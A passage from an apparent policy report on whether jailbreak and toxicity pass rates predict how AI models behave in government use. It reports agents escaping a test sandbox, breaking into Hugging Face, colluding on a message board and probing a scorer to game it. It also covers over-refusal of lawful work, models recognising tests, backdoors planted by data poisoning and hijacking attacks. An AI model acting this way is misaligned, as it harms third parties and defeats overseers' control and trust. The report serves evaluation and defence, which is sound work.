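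Anthropic also told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. This is a sound approach, and a battery that scores only replies can underestimate how well it works. An operator that notices a suspicious series of requests and closes the account may stop an attack even when the model would have complied. In GAO's tests, though, the investigators got past every platform's protections, including any account suspensions they encountered.

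GAO also ran only one test on each platform. A single successful attack is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 100%. If all four platforms had the same chance of failing, four failures in four tests would put that chance above about 47%, but nothing suggests that the platforms were equally vulnerable. The tests are strong evidence that these safeguards could fail, but there were too few to estimate well how often they did.

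*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users and tested consumer products. A department might use the same model with a different system prompt and stricter filters, and require staff to log in under their own names. These protections could make an attack harder to carry out or easier to trace. But the department's version might also have access to tools and confidential files that the consumer version lacks, which would give an attacker more to gain. The tests therefore show that a department shouldn't rely on the model's built-in safeguards alone, but they don't measure how well its own configuration would resist attack.

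The other important limit is that GAO doesn't appear to have measured how much the AI added, which it could have done by giving a similar group of people the same goal and an ordinary search engine. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The platforms would have added little to the danger if the group with the search engine had taken 14 hours, and a great deal if it had failed after a month.

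A comparison with web search matters most when the concern is public information that could help someone do harm. It matters much less for an assistant that works with sensitive files, because an outsider can't find a claimant's medical history or a classified report with a search engine. If an attacker extracts either through the assistant, the entire leak is attributable to the assistant.

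## Are toxicity and jailbreak resistance the properties that sensitive work depends on?

A pass rate can be accurate and still measure the wrong property. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Toxicity and jailbreak prompts can be a valid test of whether a model avoids abusive language and refuses harmful requests, but they are a poor test of whether officials can rely on its summaries or trust it with claimants' files.

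### What each use needs

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of their security and "fitness for use". What makes a language model fit depends on the job:

| Property | Benefits chatbot | Document assistant | Agent on a classified network | Does a toxicity and jailbreak battery measure it? |
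|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding abusive language | Essential | Useful, but it must be able to quote abuse | Minor | Yes |
| Refusing harmful requests | Important | Important | Important, with exceptions for lawful work | Yes |
| Accuracy | Essential | Essential | Essential | No |
| Confidentiality | Essential if it can read case files | Essential | Essential | Only if the buyer adds goals about its own files |
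| Resistance to hijacking | Minor if it reads only users' messages | Essential | Essential | Only if the attacks arrive in documents or other material |
| Even-handedness | Essential between groups of claimants | Essential | Essential for political analysis | Barely, since a slanted answer can be polite |
| Willingness to do lawful work | Important | Essential | Essential | No, since a refusal counts as a pass |
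| Secure code | Not needed | Rarely needed | Essential if it writes programs | No |

The battery fits the chatbot best, because members of the public will try to provoke it, but the battery still misses wrong answers about eligibility. It is least suited to the agent, because a toxicity classifier could not detect that the agent had altered records or written a program with a security hole.

### When a bad score is the right behaviour

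Suppose an analyst asks the document assistant to summarise an extremist group's recruitment posts. An accurate summary has to include the group's intended targets and may need to quote slurs and threats. A toxicity classifier could flag this summary and pass a vaguer one that left out the threat. A better test would check whether the summary attributes the abuse to the group and adds none of its own.

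Jailbreak scores have the opposite problem, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

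F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models tested, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. Models that scored higher on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 (−1 would be a perfectly inverse relationship). A buyer who chooses the model with the highest refusal score will therefore tend to get one that refuses legitimate work more often.

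### How often do models refuse lawful military work?

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans to write realistic, common queries that a model might treat as unsafe, then tested 31 public models on the resulting 221 queries. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 66.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite flatly refused 98.2%.

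The settings mattered as well as the model. One version of xAI's Grok 4.1 answered 58.1% of the queries with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 16.6% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank for 12.8%, probably because a separate filter blocked the reply. A department might be able to have such a filter removed, but refusals learned in training are harder to change.

These figures don't show how often models would refuse soldiers' requests in ordinary use, because the veterans chose queries that models were likely to refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, so they have an interest in showing that general models refuse too much. They measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right.

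*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. No model refused more than 1.7% of them. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' queries.

The two results are compatible because Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions to keep out violent content that might trigger safety filters, while the veterans looked for queries that would trigger them. Together, the results suggest that models will discuss the rules of war but often refuse questions about how to fight. Even so, some models refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage".

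A low refusal rate didn't guarantee good answers either. The best models in *ARMOR 2025* averaged 95.4% accuracy, and the worst averaged 81.1%. The models did worse when weighing competing duties than when identifying facts. Johns and colleagues caution that a high score shows competence at structured questions but doesn't show readiness to act alone.

A department that wants to measure over-refusal should collect queries from its own staff. FitzGerald and colleagues had other models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' queries, and every public model answered a larger share of the variations than of the originals. Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, answered 17.5% of the originals and 69.3% of the variations. A test written by a model could therefore badly underestimate how often staff will meet refusals. Both studies cover only military work, and police officers or intelligence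 analysts might get different results.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek R1's willingness to answer military queries looks less attractive given its developer's security record. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

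CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Attackers' instructions were still 12 times as likely, on average, to hijack agents running on it as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious programs and stole login details. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives some of the more detailed figures:

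| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to leak two-factor login codes after a hijacking attack | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Repeated such narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Solved tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |

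One of the American models performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

Absolute rates help a buyer judge how much each gap matters. CAISI reports in its summary that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models did, but in English the gap was only two or three percentage points, compared with 86 on jailbreaks. The narratives would matter little for a benefits chatbot that works in English, but they could matter a great deal to an analyst who uses the model to summarise Chinese documents.

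A buyer who tested only in English could miss this problem. In November 2025, CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then.

According to Ticong, CAISI ran copies of the models on its own computers, so its results don't cover DeepSeek's own service, which might add filters. The political test covered only Chinese narratives, and an American model that did well on it could still be slanted about American politics. CAISI was also following instructions in a White House plan to study Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a good reason for outside researchers to repeat the tests, though political pressure is unlikely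 to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

DeepSeek did worse than the American models on all the main security tests, so a buyer would have seen the problem even from a single combined score. The results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, were more mixed. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at the time.

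CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model, planting them in emails, calendar events and documents. It used a separate trial to pick the most effective attack for each situation, as a real attacker might, and GLM-5.2 was never hijacked. CAISI then used software that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other downloadable models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one attacker task and one route of attack, so it is weak evidence about other tasks and routes.

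GLM-5.2 also did well on a conventional jailbreak test. CAISI sent it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public ones. The model refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker would often have gained nothing by using it.

But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI gave it tools and asked it to turn known web browser flaws into working attacks, without saying that the purpose was malicious. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but if they were independent, they rule out a refusal rate above about 26% with 95% confidence. CAISI suggests that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent such help when the request isn't openly malicious. A later test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards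 didn't stop this kind of work either.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

A buyer who saw only the results of the 30 malicious requests would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was cautious about cyberattacks. The importance of the exploit result depends on how the model is used. For an assistant that only summarises documents, it is almost irrelevant, and the hijacking results matter far more. A government team that tests its own networks might want a model that will write exploits. But if such a model ran as an agent on a classified network, a malicious insider could get capable help from it.

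CAISI states several limits of its own:

- Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers can remove its refusals, so the tests show only how easily people can misuse it through prompts.
- CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Z.ai's service might give different results.
- CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on and GLM-5.2 with none added. This matches how people would normally run them, but some of the difference may come from the filters.
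- The biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Even a set of tests that covered jailbreaks, hijacking and political slant could miss a failure that appears only in certain contexts. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike describes one in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It asked DeepSeek R1 and several other models to do 50 programming tasks. The system prompt contained an instruction to generate code and, in most runs, a description of who or what the code was for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. These details were irrelevant to the tasks.

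CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each task five times with each version:

121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 replies per model

Without the extra details, 19% of R1's replies contained vulnerable code. This was an ordinary result: Lawfare reports 16% for one Western model. When the prompt mentioned the Tibetan control system, R1's rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

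R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but it then refused to write the code. CrowdStrike had run the model without external filters, so it concluded that the refusals came from the model itself.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. One version had no working login check, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for football fans had much milder flaws.

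CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write bad code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have given certain names negative associations that also affected its code. A deliberate backdoor could produce a similar pattern, but CrowdStrike has no evidence of one.

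The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 replies, and 27.2% seems to be the largest increase among 120 comparisons. The largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. A language model graded the code, and a person who checked 85 of its verdicts found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike also sells protection against insecure software, and it tested a January 2025 model that DeepSeek has since replaced.

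The method is useful whatever the exact figure. A department could give a model the same tasks with and without the names, places and projects that will appear in its real system prompt, then compare the quality of the work. Jailbreak tests would probably miss this problem, because the requests are harmless and the model appears to comply.

### The case for toxicity and jailbreak tests

Toxicity and jailbreak tests still catch failures that a government can't tolerate. A department could break the law if its chatbot threatened or harassed people, and one abusive reply could badly damage public trust in the service. If xAI had run toxicity tests after changing Grok's system prompt, it might have caught the problem before Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025.

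The tests are also cheap and may soon be much cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a method from educational testing that chooses each question based on the previous answers. They closely estimated models' scores on several benchmarks with about ten prompts instead of the usual hundreds, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. One of these benchmarks measures over-refusal, so a buyer could add that test for almost nothing. However, the method first needs results from many other models, and the short test can't be more valid than the full benchmark.

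Supporters can also argue that a developer whose model fails these tests has probably been careless about safety in general. If so, scores on different safety tests should be correlated, and they are when the tests are closely related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between two tests of refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues compared a jailbreak test with a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and found a correlation of 0.72 after allowing for the models' general knowledge. Because the comparison covered only 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97.

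Scores on different properties have little correlation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how strictly models refuse requests and how truthful they are. Wang and colleagues ran agent tests on 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22 across the tests.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated only weakly. They note that a concept such as bias may have several parts, so weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad. They also found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model as judge than if both were meant to measure the same thing. Some of the agreement between safety scores may therefore come from the grading.

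*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) breaks down the results of five benchmarks by type of harm. The benchmarks ranked 13 models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.84), but not on hate and violence (0.39) or privacy (0.29). Many of the privacy prompts were requests for help spying on someone, so a model that did well on them might still leak a department's files.

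Khan and Hadfield-Menell did find that the safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whichever benchmark they used. A very low pass rate is therefore a useful warning, and DeepSeek's results fit that pattern. A high pass rate is much weaker evidence about other properties, so a department that relies on one could choose a model that is easily hijacked by instructions planted in the documents it reads. Of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the best score for not carrying out harmful tasks, perhaps partly because it was too weak to finish them. It also had the second-worst score for resisting planted instructions, which succeeded in 68% of the valid tests.

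## Does behaviour in the test predict behaviour in deployment?

The system officials use may behave differently from how it did in testing, even if the buyer chose the right properties, tested them with strong attacks and had people check the grades. It may have different parts from the tested system, or change after the test. The model may also recognise tests, or its training may have left it with behaviour that no test prompt triggers.

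### When the deployed system isn't the tested one

Small differences in configuration can move a pass rate a long way, as Grok 4's scores with and without a system prompt showed.

Running a model inside agent software can lower its benchmark score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models that received benchmark questions directly with the same models inside agent set-ups. One common set-up splits a job into pieces, sends each piece to the model and merges the answers. It produced one extra failure for every 14 cases, or about 7 percentage points. With a loss that large, a model with a 97% pass rate would fail about 10% of cases instead of 3%. Part of the loss may come from the test itself, because the model can receive instructions written for multiple-choice questions in a format they don't fit.

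Buyers also can't count on a good harness (the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions) to make up for a weak model. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in the same harness. Both passed 97.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points. Weaker models often caused harm in every harness.

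A document assistant also retrieves files before it answers, a step that most batteries leave out. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval could make a model less safe, even when both the model and the documents were safe on their own. Some existing red-teaming methods also worked less well on models with retrieval, so a system could become less safe and still get a better pass rate.

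*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) re-examines this finding and offers two possible explanations. Retrieval may be dangerous only when the retrieved documents are dangerous, in which case a department could screen its files. Or the model's safety training may be weaker on long prompts full of words related to a dangerous request. Screening would then do little for a police force, whose ordinary files are full of such words.

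Departments may also fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit their work. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with plainly harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of these requests. After a light form of training on 1,600 examples, the versions with weakened refusals complied with 34% to 59% without a jailbreak.

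The kind of data mattered. With the light training method, training on general instructions and answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions of the seven main models. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly didn't weaken refusals, although the maths problems did in one model. But a buyer can't predict the result from the data alone, because runs that differed only in their random starting point produced compliance rates up to 26 points apart.

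Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activations. They then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds of request as well in every fine-tuned version as in the original model. Just before the answer began, it kept a median of 38% of the original separation in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. This suggests that fine-tuning preserves the information that a request is harmful but weakens its connection to refusing.

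Other studies also found that the effect is common and hard to predict. *SafeTune* (2026) found that 15 of 16 harmlessly fine-tuned models refused less often than the originals, and recommends measuring every version that goes into use. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a measure of unsafe answers rose from 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B to 61.2 for one medical version, but only to 4.8 for another.

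Measurements of how fine-tuning affects safety are unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), from Canada's National Research Council, reports surprisingly large swings in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the benchmark or the judge. Fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent replies, which automated judges graded unreliably. Cao and colleagues also tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may be less affected. A department that fine-tunes one should still treat the vendor's pass rate as a result for a different model.

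### When a result should expire

Systems also change after the buyer has accepted them. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. The frequency of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments complicate this comparison, but a customer might never hear about them.

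Attackers improve too, as CAISI's hijacking experiment showed. A result should therefore lapse when something changes that could plausibly alter the model's replies or what an attacker could gain from them:

| Change | What should happen to the old result |
|---|---|
| New model version, or any fine-tuning | Void, so repeat every test |
| New system prompt or filter | Void for every property it could affect, which is usually most of them |
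| New tool, document source or permission | Void for leaks and hijacking, though toxicity results may still be useful |
| New users or more sensitive data | Still accurate for the old attacks, but the buyer may need different attacks and a stricter limit |
| New attack that works on similar models | No longer enough for acceptance until the buyer has tried the attack |
| No known change | Lapses on a date set in advance |

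Vendors can update a hosted model without changing its name. A buyer can ask for a fixed version, or regularly rerun a small set of prompts to look for changes. With 500 prompts, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% would increase the expected number of failures from 5 to 25, which a buyer would probably notice. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would add only two or three failures, which could easily be chance. A check of this size can reveal a broken safeguard, but it is too small to confirm that the original failure rate still holds.

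### When the model can recognise a test

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

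*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer transcripts, selecting the best questions for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These experiments show what models can do when asked, but developers have also found models saying unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model), in which the rate of such explicit remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model because the model made such remarks too often for the results to be reliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language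 Models* (2026).

In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A battery that puts hundreds of forbidden requests into the same ten templates probably contains equally obvious cues.

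Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

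If the behaviour does change, a pass rate can be badly wrong. Let *r* be the share of prompts that the model treats as a test, *f*₁ its failure rate on those prompts and *f*₂ its failure rate on the rest:

failure rate = *r*·*f*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*f*₂

Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time when it treats a prompt as a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts as tests, its measured failure rate is about 0.5%. If it mistakes 5% of real use for a test, its failure rate in service is about 4.8%, almost nine times as high. Adding more test prompts would make the buyer more confident in the measured rate without reducing this gap.

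A test can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model may misbehave because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences. For jailbreaks, the gap between test and deployment may be smaller than in the example. A real attacker's message can look just like a test prompt, so a model that is careful in tests may be equally careful with the attacker. The greater worry is misbehaviour during work that looks ordinary, such as an agent exceeding its permissions.

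One remedy is to build the test from real usage. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation between a user and an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then looks for misbehaviour. Signs of test awareness appeared in these simulated conversations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, by all three of the team's measures.

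Agents are harder to test this way, because their tools act on files and networks that keep changing. The team used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A third model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, and at first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Few departments could easily reproduce this setup, but they could build tests from records of their own pilots.

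### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that training has tied to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. An attacker can create one by poisoning a developer's training data.

Planting a hidden trigger in a model may take very little data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number stayed about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a large commercial model to leak files.

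A test battery has almost no chance of finding a well-chosen trigger, even though the person who planted it could set it off on the first try. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. A battery containing a million different three-word sequences would have a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

Training can also produce conditional behaviour that nobody intended. CrowdStrike's finding that politically sensitive names made DeepSeek R1's code less secure may be an example. OpenAI found another when it investigated an incident in 2026. During training, it had asked an agent to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to copy the hidden original and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. Agents learned to probe their surroundings this way particularly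 when the tools they expected were missing or broken. A test battery in which every tool works would therefore probably miss this behaviour.

### The agents that left their test environment

The incident took place in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn specified software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal store.

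Agents found a previously unknown flaw in the store and used it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of its production server workers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and announced it the next day.

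The research organisation METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI could redact the report, and some details may be wrong because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

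An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and one agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server. Kelley (2026) reported on August 4 that GPT-5.6 models were available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which has FedRAMP authorisation (*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

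The release isn't necessarily inconsistent with the incident, because the commercial version has safeguards that the tested one lacked. OpenAI later created a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products could reduce the compromise rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's report attributes this reduction to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. Checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of METR's investigation. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) warns against treating the reduction as a general safety multiplier. The remaining risk also depends on the starting rate. If it were 50%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.5%, or 50 compromises in 10,000 runs. FedRAMP authorisation of the cloud service doesn't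 settle the question either.

A toxicity or jailbreak score almost certainly couldn't have predicted the incident. OpenAI had given the agents an authorised task, and the harm came from how they tried to complete it, not from abusive output or a user tricking them. Jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals in the version it tested, so a high score for the commercial GPT-5.6 wouldn't have applied to that version, and a low score for the tested version would have shown only that reduction.

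The agents' earlier conduct gave better warnings. In May, they had begun leaving notes for each other in the software store. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. A more relevant test would give an agent an impossible task and a forbidden way to appear to succeed, then record what it does. A department could run such a test on an isolated copy of its own network before giving an agent access to the real one.

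The Hugging Face attack was unusually large, but it wasn't the only such case. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that, the day before, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

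### Do safety scores predict incidents?

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT also contains some of the best public evidence on whether test scores predict behaviour in deployment. Williams and colleagues compared their simulated conversations with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models and is fairly close to a typical test battery. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half from one model to the next. Scores on Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the simulated conversations did so 92% of the time.

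Simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. Its worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

These results come from one company's tests of its own models. They exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, access through OpenAI's programming interface and conversations with attached files, which together cover much of what a department would use. The study measured how often misbehaviour occurred in ordinary chats, but the incidents that matter most to a department may be very rare. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs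 once in 10 million.

Outside testers can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used newer OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 chats collected in 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the estimated failure rates were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. Estimation errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of failure most closely connected to agents as for the others. The method is therefore more promising for a benefits chatbot than for an agent with tools.

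NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, which should at least prevent training to the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST cautions that early results shouldn't be taken to predict performance across all real-world uses, and that publishing them isn't government approval.

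No public study appears to have compared models' jailbreak or toxicity pass rates with the serious incidents the models later caused. Such a study would need reliable incident records, and METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst. It would also need many deployments. Suppose 5% of deployments with high pass rates had a serious incident within a year, compared with 10% of those with low pass rates. Researchers would need about 430 deployments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few departments will run that many, so agencies would have to pool their records, including records of systems that passed every test but later had serious incidents.

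## What can a pass rate be used for, and what evidence must stand beside it?

No study has shown that pass rates predict serious incidents, but officials still have to choose between models. A pass rate can help with some of their decisions, but other decisions need evidence that no test battery provides.

### The case for a fixed threshold

A buyer can run the same tests on every bidder's model and repeat them after every update. A vendor that promised a 95% pass rate can't argue that 88% is close enough. If the buyer publishes the threshold before seeing any scores, an official who wants to admit a weaker model has to waive the rule openly. Such a threshold would have made it easier for outsiders to judge GSA's handling of Grok.

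*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes standard safety thresholds for AI that the Pentagon buys. Vendors would have to take part in tests before winning a contract, and a central repository would let officials compare models over time. The proposal includes about $10 million a year in additional testing funds, which is small next to the cost of a failed contract.

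The memo supports thresholds as part of a wider programme of tests, but doesn't suggest a figure for any of them. It recommends much more than a general battery, including simulations of particular missions and an internal red team that can use classified information about threats. It doesn't support approving a model on its toxicity score.

An official who can't change a fixed threshold may still be able to get around it by choosing an easier battery or changing the weights. The buyer therefore has to fix the battery, the weights and the judge in advance too.

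### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that four commercial models under Pentagon contract would probably not meet the usual thresholds for systems that support critical military work. Khlaaf thought proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed. The department had also recently halved its operational testing office. Khlaaf accepted that purely experimental contracts might not need such tests.

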